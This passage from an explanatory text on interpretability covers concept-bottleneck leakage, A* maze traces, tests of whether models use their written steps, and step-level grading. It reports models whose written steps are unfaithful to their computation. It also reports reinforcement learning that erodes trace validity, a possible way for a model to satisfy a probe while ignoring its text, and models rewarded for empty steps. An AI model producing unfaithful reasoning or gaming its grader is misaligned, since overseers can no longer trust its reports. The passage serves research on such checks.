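Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on knees, but it added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points of error on birds. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the bird attributes alongside the species instead of before it. This network had the lowest error of all, 16.2%, but changing one of its predicted attributes has no effect on the species, because the network doesn't use the attributes to compute the species, like the unused carry in 47 + 38.

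### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist sees that the network has missed a bone spur, they can correct its score and have $f$ recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the network's scores with the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on knees from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

Correcting all the concepts at once shows which part of the network is at fault. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), this cut the error of an independently trained knee network from 0.44 to 0.16, so most of the error came from misreading the X-rays rather than from combining the concepts wrongly.

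Corrections helped on birds too, but they made a large difference only when they covered several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic, because they assume that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species have the same attributes.

This correction changes one answer but not the weights, so the network may miss a similar bone spur in the next X-ray. A lasting repair would probably require training $g$ on more labelled examples, which Koh and colleagues did not test. A radiologist also has to notice that the concept is wrong, whereas for addition a program can check for such errors on millions of inputs.

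Corrections made the answers slightly worse in one jointly trained knee network. Its $\lambda$ was very low, at 0.01, so training had put little weight on the concepts. The network's second part had apparently learned to use information in the scores other than the concepts they were supposed to represent.

### How a score can carry more than its concept

Suppose a network has to tell crows from ravens in an equal number of photographs of each, and one of its concepts is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the correct value is always 1 and gives no information about the species. If the network gives every bird a score of 0.85, the usual loss for the concept is $-\ln 0.85 \approx 0.1625$.

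Now suppose it gives crows 0.83 and ravens 0.87. The average loss is

$$\frac{-\ln 0.83 - \ln 0.87}{2} = 0.1628$$

which is almost the same. Both scores still count as "yes", so the concept is correct for every bird. But $f$ can now identify every bird by checking whether the score is above 0.85. Researchers call this leakage. Joint training encourages it, because the answer improves a great deal at almost no cost to the concept.

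If a person confirms that a crow has black wings and sets the score for that concept to 1, $f$ will identify the crow as a raven. The answer changes from right to wrong even though the concept was right both before and after the edit.

Margeloiu and colleagues found strong signs of leakage when they trained networks to grade knees using only one concept at a time. Predicting the grade from a single concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained networks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so their single score must have carried much more information than the concept itself.

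The sequential networks also did slightly better than the true value for nine of the ten concepts, even though $g$ finishes learning before anyone trains on the answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated the reason with an extreme case. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained $g$ on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values could not help decide whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, trained afterwards on $g$'s scores, got this right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

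Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how close the image is to the boundary between "yes" and "no". Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, so the score contains information about which digit the image shows. In the bird example, ravens might score higher because their wings look blacker in photographs, even if the model was never trained to encode the species.

The bird labels have another weakness. To remove noise from the original labels, Koh and colleagues gave all the training birds of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. A network could therefore recognise the species from the whole picture and then output that species' attributes. This would reverse the intended order of the steps, but checking the attributes would not reveal it. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected each attribute's score and found that "wing pattern" depended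 on the entire bird, while "leg colour" did not depend particularly on the legs. We'd expect this if the network identified the species first, but Margeloiu and colleagues caution that such maps may not suit this kind of network.

### Measuring leakage

Since the scores usually fall on the correct side of 0.5, comparing them with the labels does not reveal leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by how much more the score $\hat{c}$ reveals about the answer $y$ than the true concept $c$ does:

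$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0, \; \frac{I(\hat{c}, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty knowing the score or the concept removes. With equal numbers of crows and ravens, $H(y)$ is one bit. The score removes all of it and the true concept removes none, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

They compared pairs of networks that looked equally good on ordinary measures. To test whether the networks used the concepts properly, they replaced every concept score with its correct value and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a final part trained on correct values from the start.

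| Task | Concepts correct | Answers correct | Shortfall with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table of numbers | 99.3% | 99.0% | None |
| | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Simple 2D shapes | 99.3% | 96.5% | None |
| | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Simple 3D shapes | 100% | 100% | None |
| | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The two networks for 3D shapes got every concept and every answer right, yet one failed on most inputs when it received the correct concepts. The leakage scores distinguished the two networks in every pair. Across eight datasets, the correlation between these scores and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

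However, a low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 comparison of four designs, the lowest leakage score was 0.0017. That design scored low because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts didn't have to carry any extra information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that should also catch such a network. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the network. The labels then carry no information about the image or the answer, so a network that depends on its concepts should do little better than guessing. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier design that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly.

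### What it costs to prevent leakage

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train the second part on the correct values. Crows and ravens then both score 1, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.87 disappears. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in such networks. Rounding resembles Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's restriction on what passes between steps, except that a list of concepts may leave out something essential, while their states contained everything the algorithm needed.

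When Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts from five datasets, the highest accuracy possible using the true values of the remaining concepts fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. A network with graded scores can avoid much of this loss by leaking. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this on a task that depended on three concepts, only two of them labeled. The true values of those two allowed a score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A jointly trained network reached 0.999 by encoding the third concept in its scores for the other two.

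They also gave the network a spare unit, hoping it would represent the missing concept there. The unit did not do so consistently, and the other scores still leaked. Rounding does not fully prevent leakage either, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about the images than one might expect. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also notes that leakage can occur with yes-or-no values, though it is weaker.

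Giving the concepts more weight in the loss reduces leakage but does not remove it. Parisini and colleagues found that beyond a certain weight the network may stop learning the task properly, or leak more again. A second part that is too simple also encourages leakage, because the first part then has to do some of the combining.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should often accept leakage and control it. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a network that can use only those concepts will be inaccurate. On a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts, a network designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A network with the same concepts plus 500 activations with no assigned meaning identified 73.3%.

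The second network still responded well to corrections because of an extra term in its loss:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \ell\big(f(c, r), \; y\big)$$

where $c$ is the list of correct concept values, $r$ is the set of extra activations, and $y$ is the correct answer. The term penalises the network if it gets the answer wrong after somebody has corrected all its concepts. It is related to the swap training in the previous section, since both train the network on what happens after a change to its intermediate values.

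Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which five inputs had the largest weights for each species in the leaky and leak-free networks. On average, the two networks shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two leak-free networks trained from different random starts. So the leaky network seems to use the named concepts in much the same way as the leak-free one.

This is a good argument for using such networks when accuracy matters and people can supply corrections, but it is less reassuring for debugging. If all 22 concepts are right and the answer is wrong, the fault could be anywhere in the 500 unnamed activations or in how the network combines them. In the leak-free network, the same error points to the second part of the network or to a concept missing from the list.

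A good response to corrections also doesn't show that the scores matched their labeled concepts before the corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the extra term to an ordinary network trained without a loss for matching the concepts. Corrections then improved the network's answers, even though the chosen units predicted their concepts only moderately well.

### Modules called "find" and "filter"

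Another option is to name the operations. Neural module networks build a small program from learned parts for each question. To check whether "all the dogs are black" is true of a picture, the program finds the dogs, filters them to keep the black ones, and compares the number of black dogs with the number of dogs. Each call to "find" or "filter" gives every candidate box in the picture a probability of belonging to the result.

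Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether the modules did what their names suggested. They supplied the correct program each time, so a mistake could not come from choosing the wrong one. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. Precision $P$ is the share of the module's boxes that matched the experts' boxes, and recall $R$ is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The two combine into one score:

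$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a picture contains three dogs and "find" selects two of them and a cat, then precision, recall and $F_1$ are all 2/3. The best possible average was 0.89, because some objects had no suitable candidate box.

| Counting module and training | Answers correct | Average $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible, answers only | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Restricted, answers only | 69.6% | 0.28 |
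| Restricted, with "find" and "filter" pretrained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| As above, and each module receives only its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible network answered best, but its modules mostly did not perform the tasks they were named for. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the count was still correct. The flexible counting module had access to the image features, so it could do the finding and filtering as well as the counting. Using a restricted counting module without that access was enough to raise the score from 0.11 to 0.28.

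Supervising the modules raised it to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. The labels came from a different set of images, so Subramanian and colleagues did not need new labels for this task. The last change stopped modules from picking up each other's instructions. Without it, the module meant to find llamas missed them all, apparently because it was also receiving the word "eating" and no llama in the picture was eating.

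They found a similar effect in a network that answers questions about written passages. Supervising some of its modules reduced their average error from 11.2 to 6.5 on a measure where zero is best, while the score for its answers barely changed, from 65.3 to 65.7. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the supervised version scored 78.3 and the version without this supervision scored 32.3. On images, though, the least faithful networks tended to generalise best. Faithful modules still help a developer locate errors, but these results give no general reason to expect fewer errors.

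### The cost of labels

People have to produce these labels. Labelling each of the 11,788 bird photographs for 112 attributes takes about 1.3 million judgements, and medical labels need experts. Koh and colleagues note that the labels can partly make up for this work by reducing the amount of data a network needs. With about a quarter of the knee data, a concept network did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. Adding a few labels may also take little extra work if a doctor is already examining the image.

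The usual alternative is to have other models produce the labels. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) point out that earlier methods ignored how unreliable such labels can be. They propose estimating each label's uncertainty and accounting for it in training.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, used almost no human labels. To classify restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" or "amazing flavours". A smaller model then scored how similar each review was to each concept. This was far cheaper than asking a language model about every pair of review and concept, which would have taken about 267 million queries for their largest list of concepts.

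Sun and colleagues' concept network classified 93.1% of the reviews correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary network. They then set a concept's label to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the review, and accuracy rose to 98.1%. They describe this as correcting the labels, but it also adds information about the review's class to them. A negative review that praises the lobster and complains about the price would get a zero for "amazing flavours". A leakage score that compares the network with these labels would not detect this, because the labels already contain the extra information.

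Even so, the concepts do more than restate the answer. People rated how well each concept matched the texts that activated it most, and the average across four sets of texts was 4.12 out of 5. Sun and colleagues also removed "overpriced" from the review classifier, which changed its output for 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about prices. The other 21% may be that model's mistakes, or reviews where the concept was responding to something else. Unlike correcting a single score, removing a concept changes how the network handles every later review.

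Sun and colleagues also added a concept layer to the language model Llama 3 8B. No short list of concepts contains enough information to choose the next word, so they placed an unsupervised layer beside the concept layer. To stop the unsupervised layer from duplicating the concepts, they trained a small classifier to predict the concepts from it, and trained the layer to make the classifier fail. They then set one concept to a high value and checked whether the model wrote the corresponding kind of text.

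| Texts | Concept accuracy: without / with the extra training | Intended kind of text: without / with the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.8% / 96.4% | 57% / 82% |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 98.3% / 98.6% | 69% / 95% |
| News | 94.2% / 94.4% | 52% / 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.3% / 99.2% | 21% / 76% |

The concepts were equally accurate with or without the extra training, but without it the model often ignored them when it wrote. A developer who checked only concept accuracy would have missed this difference. The concepts were also very broad, with only four for news (world, sport, business and technology).

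Newer models have much longer lists of concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Its developers can strengthen or suppress individual concepts without retraining it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts the number of concepts at more than a hundred thousand. People could check only a tiny fraction of the concepts' values by hand, so a developer looking for the first wrong value would need another model to supply the correct one.

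## Maze solving with written search steps

Language models can write out their intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer can read the steps without decoding activations. Steps written in ordinary prose are still hard to check, because a person or another model has to judge each sentence. Some researchers instead train models to write a known algorithm's steps in a fixed format, so that a program can check every line. Mazes are a convenient test case because a well-understood algorithm solves them.

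### A* search as text

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. It keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell $n$, it records the cost so far, $g(n)$, which is the number of moves from the start, and an estimate of what remains, $h(n)$. In a maze without diagonal moves, the estimate can be the distance to the goal if there were no walls:

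$$h(n) = |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|$$

In each round, A* moves the open cell with the lowest $g(n) + h(n)$ to the closed list and adds its unexplored neighbours to the open list. When it moves the goal to the closed list, it follows its records back to the start to recover the path. This path is as short as possible because the estimate $h(n)$ is never higher than the true distance to the goal.

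Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A**, trained transformers to write out this search as text, followed by the path, called the plan. One example is a 3×3 maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0). Each line of the trace gives an action, a cell's coordinates, its cost so far and its estimated remaining cost.

| Line of the trace | What happens |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | The start joins the open list |
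| close 0 2 c0 c3 | A* explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Its only free neighbour joins the open list |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | A* explores that neighbour |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | A new cell joins the open list, with a total of 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Another joins, also with a total of 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | A* breaks the tie and explores (0, 0) |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | The goal joins the open list |
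| close 1 0 c3 c0 | A* closes the goal and stops |

The plan is then (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0).

The models trained on traces reproduced A*'s output exactly for more than 90% of their test mazes, even though that output was often thousands of tokens long. They also needed far fewer training examples than models trained on plans alone. To shorten the search, Lehnert and colleagues then sampled many traces from a trained model, kept the shorter ones that still ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model on those. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the resulting model solved 93.7% of the test puzzles with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original A* program. Because this model no longer imitated A*, a developer comparing its trace with A*'s would find mismatches that were not faults.

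### Checking every line

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether models that solve mazes also write valid traces. They used the architecture of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small language model, but started from random weights and cut the vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They generated the mazes, all 30×30 grids, in five ways.

| Generator | How it builds a maze | Loops? |
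|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Takes random walks and erases any loops | No |
| Kruskal | Removes walls between unconnected regions, leaving many short dead ends | No |
| Depth-first | Digs until it gets stuck, then backs up, leaving long corridors | No |
| Drunkard's walk | Digs along a random walk, leaving open caves | Yes |
| Random walls | Turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls | Yes |

The researchers trained one model on 500,000 Wilson mazes and another on 500,000 random-wall mazes, pairing each maze with A*'s trace and plan. They tested both models on 1,000 mazes of every kind.

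The validator executes a model's trace line by line, keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace at the first line that is malformed, enters a wall, jumps to a non-adjacent cell, or closes a cell that is not open. The trace must also close the goal and lead to the plan the model gives. The validator does not check that the search was optimal, so it can accept a trace that explores cells in a different order from A*. A plan counts as correct if it is a legal path to the goal, even if a shorter one exists.

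The table gives the share of plans that were correct and, in brackets, the share of those correct plans that followed a valid trace. It also includes models trained on plans alone and models trained on traces swapped between mazes.

| Test mazes | Wilson training: no traces | Wilson training: correct traces | Wilson training: swapped traces | Random-wall training: correct traces | Random-wall training: swapped traces |
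|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% (97.7%) | 83.3% (0%) | 40.8% (89.0%) | 45.8% (0%) |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% (97.2%) | 85.0% (0%) | 44.6% (93.0%) | 51.0% (0%) |
| Depth-first | 0% | 54.0% (92.0%) | 52.6% (0%) | 19.9% (85.4%) | 29.0% (0%) |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1% | 0% | 11.7% (0%) | 62.1% (85.2%) | 95.4% (0%) |
| Random walls | 0% | 0% | 0.2% (0%) | 56.2% (81.1%) | 89.1% (0%) |

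Even the models trained only on correct traces sometimes reached a correct plan after an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues found the same in Lehnert and colleagues' models and concluded that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct plan, because otherwise the figures in brackets would all be 100%.

Validity is a demanding standard because a single bad line makes a whole trace invalid. If a trace had 600 lines and errors were independent, one wrong line in about 2,900 would reduce the share of valid traces to 81%. On the mazes it was trained on, the Wilson model nearly always wrote a valid trace before a correct plan.

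The link weakened on longer searches. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, then tested it on mazes with varying trace lengths.

| Length of A*'s trace | Correct plans | Correct plans with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 tokens | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
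| 4,000 to 4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

They also report giving a Wilson-trained model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space. A* would solve these easily, but the model solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. The model had therefore learned to write A* traces for mazes like those it was trained on, but had not learned a search procedure that works on any grid.

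The validator could at least show where each trace first went wrong. Across all five kinds of maze, 36% of the Wilson model's outputs first failed on a malformed line, and 10% on closing a cell that was not open. In another 8%, the search was legal but led to a different plan from the one the model wrote, so the written plan did not simply follow from the trace.

Finding the first error can help with repair. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) looked for the first mistake Claude Haiku 4.5 made in each part of its procedure for solving 10×10 mazes, and supplied a corrected example of that step. When the model had no picture of the grid, these examples helped substantially more than correct examples from randomly chosen steps.

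### Traces from other mazes

To make the swapped training sets, Valmeekam and colleagues paired each maze and its correct plan with the A* trace of an unrelated maze. The models learned to write traces that looked normal but often began at the wrong cell or ran through walls. None of these traces was valid, yet the models solved about as many mazes as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes many more. The advantage on random-wall and drunkard's-walk mazes remained when the researchers retrained the models from different random weights and when they shuffled the traces differently.

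As the share of swapped traces in a smaller Wilson training set rose, accuracy first fell and then recovered. It eventually matched or exceeded the accuracy of the model trained only on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the training traces matters more than their correctness.

One possible explanation is that any trace gives a model more computation before it writes the plan. A transformer runs once for every token it writes, and later tokens can use the activations from earlier ones. A model trained without traces has to start writing the plan immediately. A model trained on meaningless filler of the same length would help test this, but the study did not include one.

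The results were different when Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces written in English.

| Training | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, but swapped traces no longer helped compared with plans alone. On depth-first mazes, only correct traces raised the score, and with those traces, every correct plan came after a valid trace. The researchers point out that the pretrained model may have seen maze problems before, so it had less to gain from extra computation. Still, how much a trace's content matters seems to depend on the model and the task.

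### Rewarding only the plan

Developers of large language models usually follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its successful attempts are made more likely. Valmeekam and colleagues trained each model this way on 10,000 new mazes, using a method that compares 16 attempts at the same maze. The table shows each model's results on its own kind of maze.

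| Model | Correct plans: before / after | Correct plans with a valid trace: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% / 89.6% | 97% / 98% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% / 99.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% / 89.1% | 81.1% / 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% / 98.5% | 0% / 0% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy in every case, but the random-wall model lost much of the trace validity it had gained from earlier training. Across the five kinds of maze, the share of its outputs whose first error was closing a cell that was not open rose from 18% to 40%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement and missed the departure from the target procedure that the validator detected. Reinforcement learning did not have this effect on the Wilson model, so a developer would need to keep checking the traces during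 training to know whether they remain valid.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use these and other results in *Position* to argue that researchers should stop calling such text "reasoning" or "thinking". They worry that a plausible trace gives readers false confidence in the answer. Their objection does not cover research into how the text helps the model itself, or text that has an effect outside the model, such as a command to a software tool. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues recommend checking the solution independently in safety-critical work. This is easy for a maze, but a developer learns only that a plan is wrong, not which step caused the problem.

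### Correct answers after invalid steps

In September 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers repeated the test on a task with longer chains of dependent steps. For *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer et al., 2026), they trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs there are in a salt marsh.

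All arithmetic is modulo 23. There are 18 + 3 = 21 manatees in each marsh, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14. A program has the list of quantities each step should use, so it can check both the choice of quantities and the arithmetic.

The models trained on problems that needed up to 15 operations. Some trained on traces from other problems, and some on traces in which the researchers had shuffled the tokens of the opening sentences. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

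| Training | 1 to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Swapped traces | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No traces | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

On the word problems, swapped traces did worse than no trace within the training range and were useless on the hardest problems, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the unfamiliar mazes had a new layout but the same grid size, while harder word problems require more steps in sequence than a network can do before writing its first token. Earlier experiments they review fit this explanation, since meaningless filler tokens helped models with calculations they could do in parallel but did not replace a chain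 of dependent steps.

The jumbled traces show that text can be useful without being readable. No trace from this model passed the checker, but the jumbled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was well formed. Jumbling the first 30% of sentences cut accuracy on 20-operation problems to 43.5%, so order did matter once enough sentences were jumbled.

The model trained only on correct traces also wrote some invalid traces before correct answers. This happened for 0.5% of its correct answers on 15-operation problems, 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces were well formed and had no arithmetic errors. The checker rejected those only because they did not match the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

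On problems with 23 operations, the model gave 377 correct answers after a step that used the wrong inputs. In 234 of those cases, the step still produced the right value, as it would if the model used the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands and both were 21. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero, so the error did not affect the answer. A correct answer after an invalid trace therefore does not show that the model ignored the trace, since it could have followed every line, including the mistake.

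Even when a trace is valid, the model may not have used it. An invalid line is evidence of a mistake in the text, but finding out what the network computed requires looking inside the network, or changing the text and observing what the network does next.

### Comparing the text with the computation

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of a three-million-parameter transformer trained on A*-style traces of an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, the model might try 6 × 75 = 450, fail to reach 425 from there, return to the original numbers and then write 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425.

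Probes could predict from the model's activations whether its final answer would be correct. They were better than chance early in the trace, and near the end they scored about 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But pushing the activations towards "correct" did not reliably improve the answers. In one of the better trials, with 256 problems, it corrected five answers and spoiled three. A developer could use these probes to spot runs that are likely to fail, but not to fix them. Darade and Thorat similarly found that a value can be readable without being the one the network uses.

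In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) changed the text instead. They asked three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to multiply two-digit numbers by writing out long multiplication. For 39 × 44, the model writes the partial products 156 and 1560 and then their sum, 1716. They stopped the model before the sum and changed one partial product by up to 9. If 156 becomes 159, a model that adds the written numbers will write 1719, while one that recalls the answer or computes it some other way will still write 1716.

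They repeated this for the other partial product and counted the model as following its steps if the sum reflected either change exactly. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the activations just before the sum, to estimate it for new problems without changing the text. They also checked whether the written partial products added up to the written answer.

| Model | Follows its steps, sum adds up | Follows its steps, sum doesn't add up | Doesn't follow its steps, sum adds up | Neither |
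|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 26.2% | 7.9% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4% | 7.9% | 23.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.4% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 23.8% |

Nearly a quarter of Qwen3's solutions had steps that added up but that the model apparently did not use. These steps are the written equivalent of the unused carry in 47 + 38, and reading the solution would not reveal that they were unused. The larger Qwen3 14B got more answers right (80.5% versus 76.3%) but followed the altered partial products less often (45.6% versus 66.3%).

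Hong and colleagues combine the four categories into an agreement score from 0 to 1 by averaging two $F_1$ scores, one for detecting "follows its steps" and the other for detecting "does not follow". For Qwen3 8B, these are 0.79 and 0.39, so its agreement score is 0.59.

This score only partly measures whether the text matches the computation. Suppose a model adds its written partial products, 558 and 4340, but writes 4858 instead of 4898. The score counts this as a disagreement, although the text is a fair record of a calculation with a mistake in it. It also counts a solution as an agreement when the written sum is wrong and the model did not follow the steps.

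The researchers then trained the models to raise the score. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem and rewarded correct answers and agreement:

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\text{text and probe agree}\right]$$

They compared two ways of training on this reward with a simpler method, fine-tuning the model on every solution where the text and the probe agreed. For each model, the table shows the method that raised agreement most.

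| Model | Agreement: before / after | Correct answers: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 / 0.692 | 34.7% / 46.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.590 / 0.678 | 76.3% / 84.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.759 / 0.870 | 62.9% / 78.8% |

A model could raise its score by changing its activations to satisfy the probe while still ignoring the written steps. To test for this, Hong and colleagues altered the partial products again. Among the problems that had moved towards agreement, this changed the output in 29% of cases before training and 72% afterwards, averaged across the models. The rise over the whole test set was smaller, as we'd expect, because many problems had not changed category. This is good evidence that training made the models rely more on what they wrote, although the match was still incomplete.

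Training worked differently on two other tasks. One asked factual questions with an intermediate answer, such as who the mother of a person's spouse is, and the other added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions. Agreement rose on these tasks too, but removing the hint or replacing the intermediate answer inside the network had about the same effect as before training. The models had mainly changed what they wrote, not how they reached their answers. The text became more informative on these tasks as well as on multiplication, but only on multiplication did training bring the computation closer to a target procedure.

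These findings all depend on the probe, which was right on 83% to 91% of held-out examples across the three tasks. A second method, based on where the model attends while writing the sum, agreed with the alteration test on only 65% to 78% of multiplication problems. Developers should therefore be cautious about the result for any single solution.

### Grading each step

Researchers had begun supervising written steps in mathematics before these tests. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions to school problems, then used those marks to train a model to grade steps. Supervising the steps made little difference to the share of wrong final answers, but it reduced mistakes in the reasoning behind right ones. With reinforcement learning on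 final answers alone, at least 12.4% of correct answers had a mistake in their steps, compared with 3.8% for the best system trained with step-level grades. Hunter Lightman and colleagues (2023) also had people judge every step, and used the judgements to train a verifier that estimates whether a solution is correct. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% compared with training the verifier on final answers.

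More recent work has tested whether such grading makes the steps more faithful, usually meaning that each step agrees with the text the model received. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding only the final answer raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's task score but lowered the faithfulness of its steps from 67.7 to 63.6, as judged by another model. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both. The written steps became more accurate, but this does not show whether the model uses them. Finding that out would take a test like Hong and colleagues'.

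Step-level rewards can also go wrong. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), models learned to write correct steps that added nothing, until the researchers penalised them for it. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports inconsistent results from grading every claim in a model's reasoning, perhaps because the grader treated tentative ideas as final claims. A* traces avoid that confusion because their format separates the search from the plan, so the validator can accept a search step even if it leads to a dead end.

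## Large models that have no known target procedure

Some tasks, such as weighing the evidence on a medical question, have no known algorithm that developers could compare a large language model with. Developers could instead ask people to judge each step, or try to extract the steps from a network that has already learned the task.

### Steps that people can judge

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for human judgement in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an early 2022 essay from Ought, a research organisation that was building the AI research assistant Elicit. The essay contrasts systems trained on final results with systems made of separately trained steps that people understand. The hard part is dividing a long task into short ones that make sense by themselves. Christiano set the same condition for judging a single step.

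One of their examples is deciding whether to take iron supplements:

1. Clarify the question, including the kind of iron and the hoped-for benefit.
2. Search for studies that might answer it.
3. Ask of each study whether it covers the right question and similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Discard any study that fails one of these tests.
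5. Summarise the remaining studies. If there are none, relax the question and search again.

Developers could train a separate model for each kind of step, using human demonstrations or feedback. If the system recommended iron to someone whose iron levels are normal, the record might show that step 3 had accepted trials of people with anaemia, so the developer would know which judgement to work on. If each model receives only the written output of the previous step, later steps can't easily bypass earlier ones, much as NPI had to read its carries from the scratch pad.

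Checking steps this way is weaker than checking them against an algorithm, because a person has to decide whether a study's risk of bias is acceptable, and experts may disagree. The model that performs each step is also an ordinary network, so the record can show which step went wrong but not what went wrong inside the network.

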